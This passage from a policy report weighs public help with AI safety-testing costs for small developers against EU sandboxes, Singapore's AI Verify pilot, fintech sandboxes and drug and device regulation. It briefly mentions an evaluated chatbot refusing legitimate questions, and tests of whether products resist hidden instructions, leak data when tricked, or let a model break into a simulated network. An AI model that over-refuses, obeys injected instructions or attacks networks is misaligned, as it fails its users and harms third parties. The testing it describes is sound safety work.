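A firm probably could not have justified odds that high for CAISI in 2026. Within a few months, the center lost two directors and the official position on open weights changed in about nine days. AISI looks safer because it has long-term funding commitments and a much larger staff, but it has promised its tests to the British government, not to developers. Changes in the White House would affect independent assessors less, but a public scheme would still have to pay them.

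A law could reduce the risk by setting a deadline, as the proposal for compulsory CAISI tests does, after which a developer may release its model untested. The developer could then plan on never having to pay for its own test, and q would no longer matter to it. For open weights, though, results that come out a month after the release, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2, are too late to stop the release.

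## What have public testing services for small firms delivered?

Europe and Singapore run testing services that small firms can apply to for legal guidance, introductions to testers and, in some cases, discounts. These services mostly deal with finished products, such as hospital software or a bank's chatbot, so they would be little help to a startup that wants to know whether its model could carry out a cyberattack.

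### How a regulatory sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015, for financial technology (fintech) firms, and about 50 countries have followed. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's sandbox works. A firm applies with a testing plan, and the FCA selects firms that offer a genuine innovation for consumers and need its help. Each selected firm tests its product on a limited set of customers for six months, while a case officer helps it design the test and complete the paperwork. The firm then submits a final report and leaves the sandbox, often applying for permanent authorization.

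The EU has adopted the idea for AI. Suppose a twelve-person startup has built software that ranks job applicants, which EU law treats as a high-risk use. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the startup and a national authority agree on a sandbox plan. The authority explains what the law requires and supervises any testing in real conditions. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that this includes examining "new and complex legal questions". The authority can stop the testing if it reveals a serious risk that nobody can reduce. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons.

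Even with an exit report, the startup still has to pass a conformity assessment, the check that high-risk products undergo before sale. But the assessors must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". Regulators cannot fine the startup under the AI Act if it kept to the plan and followed their guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage its experiments do to other people.

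In the entry model, a sandbox mainly lowers C, the cost of legal advice and other compliance. Faster approval could also raise V, the expected profit. But Article 57 does not guarantee testers or computing power, so the startup may still have to pay most of R, the cost of running tests.

### Free places, but few of them

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) enter the EU's sandboxes free of charge. Authorities may recover only "exceptional costs", and must do so fairly, according to the European Commission's *Article 58* page. These costs might include an expensive evaluation by outside specialists.

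The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the deadline for every member state to have a working sandbox from August 2, 2026, to August 2, 2027. The amendment also allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, but does not require it to. The original proposal had this sandbox operating from 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

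SMEs and startups get priority, and the Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). ACT, a trade group, lobbied for the change because growing companies can lose their SME status long before they can afford a large compliance department. That is a fair argument, but the change puts a company with 700 employees in the same priority group as a twelve-person startup.

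Priority matters because there are so few places. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain, among the 27 member states, had a working AI sandbox. Five countries were building one, four had said they would, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox hosted 12 high-risk systems. In July 2026, Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) still listed a working sandbox outside Spain as a development to watch for. Others may have opened since, though the later deadline gives governments less reason to hurry.

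Spain's experience has also helped developers beyond the firms behind those 12 systems. Its AI authority used what it learned to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, which any developer can read. The cost of such legal guidance can be shared, although it falls under C.

### The EU's testing facilities

The EU has made more progress with actual testing. The Commission and member states jointly fund four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, networks of laboratories and real-world test sites for health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. The manufacturing network, AI-MATTERS, advertised free testing for startups and SMEs in 2025.

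The health network, TEF-Health, publishes the most detail. It began in 2023 with 52 partners in nine countries. According to its *Impact* page, it had served 100 organizations under 158 contracts by August 2026, and 95% of the organizations whose size it recorded were SMEs. Its catalog lists 346 services, including brain scans and tests of surgical robots.

To get a test through TEF-Health, a small firm registers and declares that it is eligible, and experts score its application, which takes about 45 working days. The laboratories then choose among the applicants and quote a price. LNE, a French laboratory, lists €6,000 to €12,000 for measuring an AI system's performance on a set of test data and €3,000 to €6,000 for checking its robustness. It is unclear whether those prices include the discount for small and medium-sized firms.

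Larger companies pay the standard rate. TEF-Health is therefore a working example of the third form of public provision described at the start, which is subsidized access to outside evaluators, priced by the customer's size.

But its rules would exclude many small and open-source developers. An applicant must be an incorporated company, so an informal volunteer project cannot apply. Nobody outside the EU and its close economic partners may own shares in the company, so a startup with an American investor cannot apply. Experts also give 15 of 100 points for a suitable budget and a solid financial track record, which new firms rarely have.

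The subsidy is also too small for frontier testing. Under the EU rule that TEF-Health applies, a company may receive no more than €300,000 in state aid over three years. At the exchange rate in Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025), the half-million-dollar test estimated earlier would cost about €427,000. A startup with its full allowance available would still have to pay the remaining €127,000 itself. A public scheme for frontier testing in Europe would need a different legal basis, or the government would have to run the tests itself for free.

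It is hard to say how much the facilities have helped. TEF-Health reports that products advanced by an average of 0.9 levels per contract on a nine-level technology readiness scale. But firms declare their own level when they apply, and TEF-Health gives no figures for similar firms that did not use its services. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025), which covers the program that funds the facilities, could not collect detailed data on SMEs and other users. This was partly because of data protection rules and partly because funded organizations had no formal duty to track who used their services.

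The cost per customer looks high so far. Even a €40 million budget, the bottom of the Commission's range, works out at €400,000 for each of TEF-Health's first 100 organizations. That overstates the final cost per organization, because the project runs until the end of 2027 and the equipment will outlast it. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the EU's testing facilities had been slow to get started.

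Many more firms have used the EU's Digital Innovation Hubs, which help companies adopt new technology. The hubs had delivered over 29,000 services by the end of 2024, about a quarter of them technology tests, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025). Users valued the services at €8,000 to €15,300 per organization. That amount might pay for one of LNE's evaluations, but it would cover only a few percent of the cost of a frontier test.

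### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore began by introducing companies to testers. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by the government's media and technology regulator, matched 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. About half of the participants were based in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes what they tested, and these are some of the cases:

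| Application | Main concern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's visitor chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions, harmful answers | Large numbers of simulated conversations |
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Outcomes compared by sex and race |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or advice about a patient | Historical data |
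| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigations | Wrong names, dates or amounts | 100 ordinary queries with errors added |
| A manufacturer's internal question-answering tool | Leaking confidential information | Attempts to trick it |

Many of the participants were large, including the banks Standard Chartered and UOB and the drug company MSD. PwC was one of the testers.

The tests were fairly cheap. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At IFP's staff rate, 50 to 100 hours would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000. Computing costs do not seem to have been significant.

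The pilot suggests that firms can share less of the cost of product tests than of model tests. Only five of the 17 cases used standard benchmarks, mostly for general problems such as offensive content. A standard benchmark cannot show whether a hospital's software summarizes that hospital's reports correctly, so testers had to find or create new data for each product, which participants found difficult. Confidentiality rules sometimes kept testers from seeing the data or even the application. Human experts reviewed the results in 14 cases. Many testers also used AI models to grade the results, but people had to check that the grading was reliable.

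Nobody outside the pilot can tell how many products passed, because the government did not ask to see the results. That probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also means the pilot offers little evidence on whether testing made products safer or helped small firms enter a market.

The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025. It works differently from the EU's sandboxes. A company applies, chooses a tester, finishes the work within three months and publishes a case study without the test results. Regulators may observe if the company agrees, but they don't approve the product. The sandbox doesn't provide computers, so the company and the tester use their own.

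The sandbox does not promise free tests either. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that guidance and introductions are free but that testers may charge, particularly if they have already done a free test in the pilot or the sandbox. In 2025 the foundation was working on a partial subsidy that would depend partly on whether the testing took place in Singapore. Applicants must also add something new to the foundation's knowledge about testing. This requirement makes sense for a research project, but it could exclude a startup with an ordinary chatbot.

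Small firms may benefit more from a newer program that accredits testers, because a startup without its own specialists has trouble telling a competent tester from a bad one. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the pilot's testers, complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for organizations without AI expertise or large security budgets. Accreditation is free for testers and lasts 12 months, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The foundation has already accredited a first group. Accreditation makes it easier to find a good tester but does not reduce what a startup pays for testing.

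Singapore also works with Japan on testing, and the two governments released a joint report in 2025 through the international network of safety institutes, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. Such research may improve testing methods for everyone, but a startup cannot use it to get its own product tested.

### Did the British sandbox help firms raise money?

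The best measurements of how sandboxes affect small firms come from finance. Cornelli and colleagues used funding records from 2014 to 2019 to study whether fintech firms raised more money after entering the FCA's sandbox.

The study first looked at 56 firms that entered the FCA's sandbox in five rounds between 2016 and 2019. In each quarter, it compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Because the FCA eventually chose all of them, this comparison avoids the most obvious bias, that chosen firms are better than rejected ones. The study then compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, matched by age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

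Both comparisons produced almost the same results. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, or about $700,000 more for an average-sized deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by roughly half, or about three percentage points from an average of 6.1%.

The change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the 15%. Cornelli and colleagues calculated the 15% from the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Because most firms raised nothing in most quarters, the size of that estimate can depend on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues did report similar results with other statistical methods.

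The benefit came quickly and faded after about two years. It was greater for smaller and younger firms, and weaker where the chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that case officers partly replaced expensive legal advice. New and foreign investors also became more common, which suggests that investors treated admission as a sign of quality. The final version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that admitted firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

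Selection bias is still a problem because the FCA picked innovative firms, and investors may have liked them for the same reasons. Matching firms by age and location does not account for the quality of their ideas. Comparing early and late entrants works better, but a firm might time its application for just before it looks for investors. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that early entrants were raising more money before they entered, which makes a large bias less likely but does not rule it out.

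In a master's thesis, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant effect of sandboxes on fintech funding in European countries between 2013 and 2021. Both findings could be right if a sandbox directs investment toward the firms it admits without increasing the total. Cornelli and colleagues argue that sandbox firms were too small to use up the money available to others, since UK venture capital investment was about £3.8 billion in 2016. But an investor who funds a sandbox firm may pass over a similar firm outside the sandbox.

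This result is encouraging for AI testing but hard to transfer to it. An extra $700,000 would pay for the half-million-dollar frontier test, though not for the full $4.5 million duty in the entry model, and it would arrive early, when a small firm is short of cash. However, the FCA's sandbox gave firms limited permission to sell products that normally need authorization, and most AI developers don't need permission to sell. And if investors backed the sandbox firms because the FCA had selected them, a testing service open to every small developer would impress investors less.

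### Testing a product and testing a model

The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes that Singapore's sandbox covers applications and explicitly excludes the general-purpose models underneath them. The startup in the earlier example fine-tuned an open-weight model to defend company networks. A tester in Singapore could check whether its product reads security logs correctly, protects customers' data and resists hidden instructions. But the product could pass all of those tests even if its model could break into a simulated network in seven runs out of ten, because the tester would not have told it to try. If the startup also released the weights, the product test would reveal even less, since other users could remove the filters and instructions that the tester examined.

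Many small firms still need product tests. A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model has legal duties concerning bias and accuracy, and its customers care about both. But these services do not address objections to the cost of *frontier* testing.

The European facilities have some of the equipment needed for frontier tests. TEF-Health's catalog includes a cyber range (a simulated network for security exercises) in Sweden and gene-editing laboratories at the Karolinska Institute. Customers can currently pay for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the customer's own product. To run a frontier test, the range would need tasks in which the model is the attacker, and staff who know how to elicit the model's capabilities. AISI and CAISI have both, but neither has an application process like TEF-Health's.

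Combining the two would make it harder to promise companies confidentiality. Singapore could promise not to look at companies' results because a faulty chatbot mostly harms the company and its customers. A government could hardly promise the same for a test that might show that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

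## What does drug regulation show about testing costs and small firms?

Public testing services for AI are too new to show whether they change who enters a market, but drug regulation has a longer record. Since 1962, American companies have had to prove that a new drug works before they sell it. Economists have measured the effects of this requirement, and governments have tried several ways to reduce the burden on companies.

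### From laboratory to approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Step | What happens | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers find a promising compound | Public grants, companies and their investors |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Scientists check whether it is safe enough to give to people | The company, sometimes with public help |
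| Phase 1 | A small trial, usually in healthy volunteers | The company |
| Phase 2 | A trial in patients, to find a dose and early signs of benefit | The company |
| Phase 3 | Large trials, often against a placebo or an existing drug | The company |
| Review | FDA staff check the evidence | Drug companies, through fees, and taxpayers |
| After approval | The company reports side effects | The company |

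A typical drug application in 1993 ran to 30 volumes and 100,000 pages, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Pharmaceutical R&D*. Companies could meet FDA staff before Phase 3 to discuss what the trials should show, which must have kept some from running the wrong trials.

Most of the money spent on drug testing goes to trials. In *Variation in the estimated costs of pivotal clinical benefit trials*, Moore, Heyward and colleagues used the industry's own pricing software to estimate the cost of 225 pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence of a drug's benefit. These trials supported 101 drugs approved from 2015 to 2017. The median cost was $19 million per trial and $48 million per drug, excluding the cost of designing the trial, overseeing the contractor and supplying the drug.

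The number of patients had the largest effect on what a trial cost, at a median of about $41,000 per patient. The number needed depends on the drug and the disease, and a small firm needs as many patients as a large one. Firms can share very little of the cost, because a trial of one heart drug cannot show that a different one works.

### Did the 1962 law reduce the number of new drugs?

Before 1962 a company had to show only that its drug was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects, and Congress required companies to prove effectiveness too.

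The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of that law in 1973. He used the size of the market for medicines to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarizes his results. The law cut the number of new drugs by about 60%, from 41 a year to 16. The number of new drugs in the United States also fell by 54% relative to the number in Britain. Peltzman estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

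Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so a fall in the number of new drugs could mean that the law was working. Peltzman tested this explanation. If doctors learn from experience that a drug doesn't work, its market share should fall after its launch, so he compared how new drugs sold over time before and after the law. He also checked experts' ratings. The economist Henry Grabowski, who reviewed the early studies, reports Peltzman's conclusion that at most about 10% of the new drugs before 1962 were ineffective, and that the proportion was about the same afterwards.

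The FDA replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Its own counts of important new drugs, which Grabowski reprints, give conflicting evidence. In the 1971 count, the average fell from 14.5 a year in 1955–62 to 9.1 in 1963–70, but in the 1974 count it barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.3. Grabowski has a better argument against the FDA. The average new drug won about 0.1% of all prescriptions both before and after the law, but that share should have risen if only trivial drugs had disappeared.

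A harder problem for Peltzman is that his model relied on demand, so he would have attributed the decline to the law even if companies had simply run out of easy discoveries around 1962. The comparison with Britain helps, since British companies would have run out too, and Britain did not formally require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Britain did tighten its safety rules in the 1960s, so the comparison probably understates the effect of regulation. Grabowski concluded that regulation was one of the main causes of the decline but not the only one. That seems right, although the 60% figure is less certain than its fame suggests.

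### Did small firms suffer more?

The entry-barrier objection is about firms, but Peltzman counted drugs. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested the objection more directly. The study grouped American drug companies by research spending and estimated how each group's research productivity changed, using British productivity trends to represent what would have happened without the FDA's rules.

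Thomas estimates that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions" in the research productivity of small American firms. The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they gained more from weaker competition than they lost from that decline. a16z and other critics predict the same pattern for AI. However, Thomas's method attributes to the FDA anything else that hurt small American firms more than British trends would suggest. The estimates would be too high if American research was shifting to big companies for other reasons.

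Small firms also seem to pay more for the same amount of testing. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) compared research spending with patient-months (one patient in a trial for one month). An extra patient-month cost the smallest fifth of firms about $11,400, 81% more than the $6,300 it cost the largest fifth.

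Firm size may not explain all of that gap. The researchers spread each firm's entire research budget over its trials, so a young company that does a lot of laboratory work and has few patients appears to run expensive trials. Small firms may also study diseases that cost more per patient. But if small AI developers faced a similar penalty, with the cost of running tests 81% higher, the small firm's expected loss without a subsidy in the entry model would rise from $1.5 million to $2.7 million. With the subsidy, it would still enter, but its expected gain would fall from $1.05 million to about $0.4 million.

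### Waiving the fee

The FDA charges $4,600,753 to review an application with clinical data in the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* says that the agency waives this fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees. The waiver does not cover the annual fee of $416,857 on each approved drug.

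A waiver of $4.6 million sounds generous until one compares it with the costs that come before it.

| Cost of developing the drug | Median, $ million | Application fee as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One pivotal trial | 19 | 24% |
| All pivotal trials for an approved drug | 48 | 10% |
| All direct research and development | 150 | 3% |
| The same, including failed drugs and the cost of capital | 708 | 0.6% |

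The first two medians come from Moore and colleagues and the last two from Mulcahy and colleagues. The medians are in older dollars than the fee, so the true shares are somewhat lower.

The timing makes the waiver even less useful. A company applies only after its trials have gone well, when it owns something valuable and should be able to find another $4.6 million. Finding money was hardest years earlier, when the company had to pay for the trials without knowing the result. An AI subsidy that refunded a filing fee would also come too late.

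The fees are more interesting as a way to pay for reviewers. The agency expects them to raise about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 before adjustments, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. According to the Federal Register, 20% of the revenue comes from application fees and 80% from annual fees on drugs already approved. Companies with products on the market therefore pay most of the cost of reviewing newcomers, which is one possible model for a levy on AI developers. When Congress introduced the fees in 1992, it required the FDA to meet performance goals in return, and approvals became faster. Small firms that receive a fee waiver also get the faster review.

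### Rare diseases get a bigger package

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 covers drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A company that develops one gets:

- seven years in which the FDA will not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease
- a tax credit, now 25% of the cost of its clinical trials (50% until 2018)
- an automatic exemption from the application fee, provided the application covers only the rare disease
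- an exemption from the annual fee, if its worldwide revenue is below $50 million

This helps much more than the ordinary waiver because trials for rare diseases can be small. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on trials for lung disease, puts the cost of a pivotal trial with 100 patients or fewer at $5.9 million. For a company running one such trial, the fee exemption is worth 78% of the trial's cost, and the tax credit is worth another $1.5 million once the company owes enough tax to use it. In the entry model, the credit lowers R, the fee exemption lowers C, and the seven years without a direct competitor raise V.

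Only the annual-fee exemption depends on the company's size. Large companies can claim the other incentives, just as they would benefit from free AI tests. The exclusive period protects the first small firm partly by keeping other small firms out of the market.

Regulators can also ask for less evidence. *From Signal to Certainty* notes that the FDA accepts a single pivotal trial where a second would be infeasible or unethical, as with some rare diseases. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that the share of approvals resting on at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–97 to 53% in 2015–17. In Moore and colleagues' sample, the median testing cost was $28 million for drugs approved on one trial and $45 million for drugs approved on two. The $17 million difference is nearly four times the application fee, but it is only a rough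 guide to the saving because the two groups contained different drugs.

That saving comes with weaker evidence. According to the lung-disease article, the trade-off is acceptable only if companies finish their follow-up studies on time and regulators enforce this.

### Free laboratories and shared trials

The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests outside researchers' compounds on a panel of 60 human cancer cell lines for free. This is close to the public testing that small AI developers want, since everybody shares one laboratory and its equipment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent agency, has another program that uses NIH contractors to do the work selected projects need before a first human trial.

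These services help with the cheap early stage of the process. A good result on 60 cell lines makes a compound worth pursuing, but the company still has to pay the $48 million for pivotal trials. Free screening also does not always favor small firms. The cancer drug paclitaxel came out of an earlier NCI search through plant extracts, and a large company, Bristol-Myers Squibb, brought it to market.

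Governments also pay for full trials. *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies* examined 182 completed Phase 3 cancer trials that had received $1.36 billion of federal money, an average of $7.5 million each. That average counts only the federal contribution, so it is not directly comparable with Moore and colleagues' $19 million. About 45% of the trials were associated with treatment guidelines or new drug approvals. The cost per new FDA approval was $123.6 million, which implies only 11 approvals. The network was very useful to doctors, who learn as much from a treatment that fails as from one that works, but it was not mainly a route to market for new companies.

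Testers comparing several treatments for one disease can share hospitals and a comparison group, as they did in Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020. Hospitals randomly assigned COVID-19 patients to usual care or one of several drugs, and more than one drug was compared with the same usual-care group. By June the trial had compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with 4,321 on usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. Among patients on ventilators, the drug cut deaths by about a third.

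Drug trials can save money by sharing a comparison group. If each group needs *n* patients, testing *k* drugs in separate trials takes 2*kn* patients, while testing them together takes (*k* + 1)*n*. With four drugs and 250 patients in each group, sharing reduces the total from 2,000 patients to 1,250. At $41,413 a patient, the cost per drug falls from $20.7 million to $12.9 million. The saving can never exceed half, however many drugs are tested, because each drug still needs its own treatment group.

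Testers could apply this to AI trials with human volunteers. In the biology experiment described earlier, each group had about 75 people and METR's estimate came to $12,400 per person. Four startups would each pay about $1.9 million to test their models separately, but about $1.2 million if they shared one internet-only group. But they would all have to be ready at the same time, and a startup that waited six months for three others might lose more than it saved.

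The RECOVERY trial did little for small firms because it mostly tested existing drugs, such as dexamethasone, which was decades old. A public body chose the questions that mattered most to patients. That was a sensible use of public money, but it is different from testing whatever product a new firm submits.

### Generic drugs reuse old evidence

The biggest saving in drug testing comes from not repeating trials. Once a patent expires, another manufacturer can sell a generic copy without running new trials of safety and effectiveness. It submits a shorter application that relies on what the FDA already knows about the drug. About 90% of American prescriptions are for generics, according to Mulligan.

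Groups that adapt a tested open-weight model could reuse its developer's test results, much as generic drug makers rely on the original drug's trials. However, these groups change the model on purpose, whereas a generic must match the original drug.

Generics also show that the wait for review can be a barrier even when the test is cheap. A 2012 law introduced fees to pay for more reviewers of generics, yet the median wait rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Approvals picked up only after 2017, when a second law required the FDA to give priority to drugs with few competitors and the agency got a new head, Scott Gottlieb, who wanted more competition. Approvals averaged 54 a month in the two years before Gottlieb took over, 73 under him and 61 in the two years after. Mulligan cannot separate the effect of the law from that of Gottlieb, but neither changed the required tests.

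Customers gain a lot from that kind of entry. An FDA analysis that Mulligan cites found that generics sold for 6% less than the branded drug when there was only one generic, and 48% less when there were two.

### Why do small firms still invent so many drugs?

Many small drug companies exist despite testing rules, which suggests that the rules have not devastated them. IQVIA, a health data company, counts 1,005 new drugs launched worldwide over 20 years and credits more than half to "emerging" companies, up from 43.5% in 2005–2009. IQVIA's definition is generous, since a company qualifies if it spends less than $200 million a year on research or has sales of up to $500 million, but most of these companies are still much smaller than Pfizer.

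This is partly because a small firm no longer needs its own trial department. *Consolidation and Competition* (Kettler, 2001) describes the arrival of many biotechnology companies that specialized in early research, and of new contract research organizations, some of them global. Thomas studied the industry when it had fewer of these contractors. Contract research organizations are the drug industry's version of third-party evaluators, and small AI developers would benefit from a similar market.

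Small firms can also avoid paying for a pivotal trial by selling their drug before that stage. Suppose a company spends $20 million on early work that has a one-in-four chance of success, and if it succeeds, the company can sell the drug to a larger one for $150 million (all invented numbers). Its expected gain is $17.5 million. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Emerging Biopharma Companies* reports that small companies used to sell or license most of their drugs before launch.

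That has partly changed. Emerging companies themselves launched 47% of novel therapies in 2018, according to the same article. Citeline's *More Small Biotechs Are Launching Drugs On Their Own* reports that they both originated and launched 40% of new US drugs in 2020. So dependence on large buyers cannot explain all of their success.

For the drugs that large companies still buy, the rules have moved small firms into competing to invent them, while the large companies keep control of what reaches patients. Critics of AI regulation could fairly say that this confirms their fear. If every promising AI startup had to sell itself to OpenAI or Google before release, the market would have little competition, even with plenty of startups. A volunteer project that gives its model away couldn't take that route, because it would have nothing to sell.

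### Where the comparison with AI fails

**Testing makes up a larger share of the cost of a drug than of an AI model.** Pivotal trials cost a median of $48 million, about a third of the median direct cost of developing a drug (the two figures come from different samples). The half-million-dollar frontier test estimated earlier is under 4% of the computing cost of a model at the EU's threshold. AI testing is also easier to share, because a simulated network can be reused for every model, which isn't true of patients in drug trials. Both differences suggest that public provision could achieve more in AI than it has in medicine.

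**AI models change more often than drugs.** A company tests a molecule once and may sell it for a decade or more, while AI developers replace their models within months and may have to test each new version. A developer that released six models a year and paid $500,000 to test each would spend $3 million a year. That is not very different from the cost of a drug's pivotal trials, which comes to $4.8 million a year when spread over ten years of sales.

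Patents let a drug company recover the cost of its trials, and let a small firm show its results to a buyer without losing the invention. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, usually with the developer's permission. Exclusive rights, the most valuable part of the orphan drug package, would therefore be no use to a project whose purpose is to let others copy its work.

Copying also makes follow-up studies less useful, because the FDA can withdraw a drug after a bad result but nobody can withdraw published weights.

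The 1962 law required proof that drugs work. Frontier testing checks only whether a model is dangerous, so it is more like the older American system of safety reviews. Under that system, reviews took about seven months on average, new drug introductions reached record levels in the late 1950s, and the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market. Critics who cite Peltzman against AI testing are using an estimate of what it cost to add the much more expensive requirement to prove that drugs work.

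**Drugs mostly harm the people who take them.** Peltzman could argue that the market would correct many mistakes, because doctors and patients stop using a drug that works poorly. That would not protect the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus made with an AI model, because they never chose to use the model. A safety test for AI could therefore be worth having even if it kept out as many small firms as Thomas's study suggests the FDA did, but the developers it kept out would still have a good claim to public help with the cost of testing.

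## What do medical devices show about shared standards and scarce testers?

Medical devices resemble AI models more closely than drugs do. They range from bandages to pacemakers, so regulators sort them by risk before deciding how much testing to require. A firm can often rely on tests of a similar product. An American firm deals with the FDA, while a firm in the EU usually has to hire a private certifier.

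### Three classes of device

American law has divided medical devices into three classes since 1976. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) describes what each class requires and cites survey estimates of the cost.

| Class | Usual requirement | Average cost to the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | The firm registers its facility | No estimate | Ventilator tubing |
| II (moderate risk) | The FDA clears the device as similar to one already on sale | $24 million and a ten-month delay | Soft contact lenses |
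| III (high risk) | The FDA approves the device on clinical evidence | $75 million | Devices unlike anything on sale |

The costs come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which had some reason to exaggerate. These figures include everything the firms spent on satisfying the FDA. The difference between $75 million and $24 million is only a rough guide to how much a firm saves when its device is in a more lightly regulated class, because the two classes contain different devices.

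The legal test for Class II is "substantial equivalence". A firm shows that its device is as safe and effective as an existing one, usually without a new clinical trial. Like generic drug approval, this reuses old evidence, but the new device may differ from the old one. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that the process was not enough to assure safety.

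Relying on similarity can also discourage improvements. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) argues that manufacturers often avoid the latest technology because it could make a new device too different from the old one. This incentive is real, although the blog favors deregulation.

A similar rule would save money for groups that adapt a tested open-weight model, but small changes could add up. Suppose a law let a new version skip the full test if its score on a screening test for hacking ability was within three percentage points of the previous version's. A model that started at 5% could reach 23% after six new versions, above a danger threshold of 20%, without any of them taking the full test. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that took the full test.

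### Free tools and approved tools

The FDA gives away some of the tools that firms need to test devices. Its catalog of regulatory science tools includes laboratory methods, computer models, and phantoms, which are objects that stand in for parts of the body. A startup developing a scanner can use a published phantom design instead of inventing its own. The catalog is the closest match in medicine to a public evaluation suite. Both lower B, the cost of building tests, more than R, the cost of running them.

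The agency also has a program for qualifying medical device development tools, such as patient questionnaires, biomarker tests and computer models. The FDA reviews each submitted tool and decides whether companies can rely on its results for a stated purpose. Once the FDA qualifies a tool, any company can use it for that purpose without proving again that it works, though the owner may charge for a license.

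AI testing has many free tools but little of this official approval. A startup can run a hacking benchmark with Inspect today, but it can't be sure a regulator would accept the result. A safety institute could partly address a16z's complaint about missing standards by stating which version of a benchmark it accepts, with what token limit and for which decision. That would cost much less than running the test for everyone.

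It is unclear how much the FDA's tools save small firms. There is better evidence about another shared resource, published guidance on what an application should contain.

### The cost of going first

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examines how long the FDA took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first firm to seek approval for a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the process than later firms, which implies about 28 months for the first firm and 21 for later ones. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for early movers.

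Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, but that they fell meaningfully after the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what to submit and how the FDA will judge it. However, the FDA may publish guidelines at about the time its staff become familiar with a device, and that familiarity alone could speed up approvals.

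Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, it also uses up 16% to 21% of the time the pioneer would otherwise have had the market to itself. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which makes sense if they find it harder to pay for months of waiting.

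In the entry model, a 7% penalty would add about $0.6 million to the small firm's subsidized costs of $7.95 million. The firm would still enter, but its expected gain would fall from $1.05 million to about $0.5 million.

Developers can share the cost of regulatory guidance, but the guidance often comes too late for the first one to need it. The first startup to train a model on virology data, for example, might have to work out with the regulator which tests apply, and the second could copy the answer. There is a good case for giving the first startup a larger subsidy, because the regulator and later applicants also learn from its test.

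### When devices moved to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, and Rogers used these moves to measure how regulation affects innovation, entry and safety. The study covers 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and dozens that it moved from Class II to Class I.

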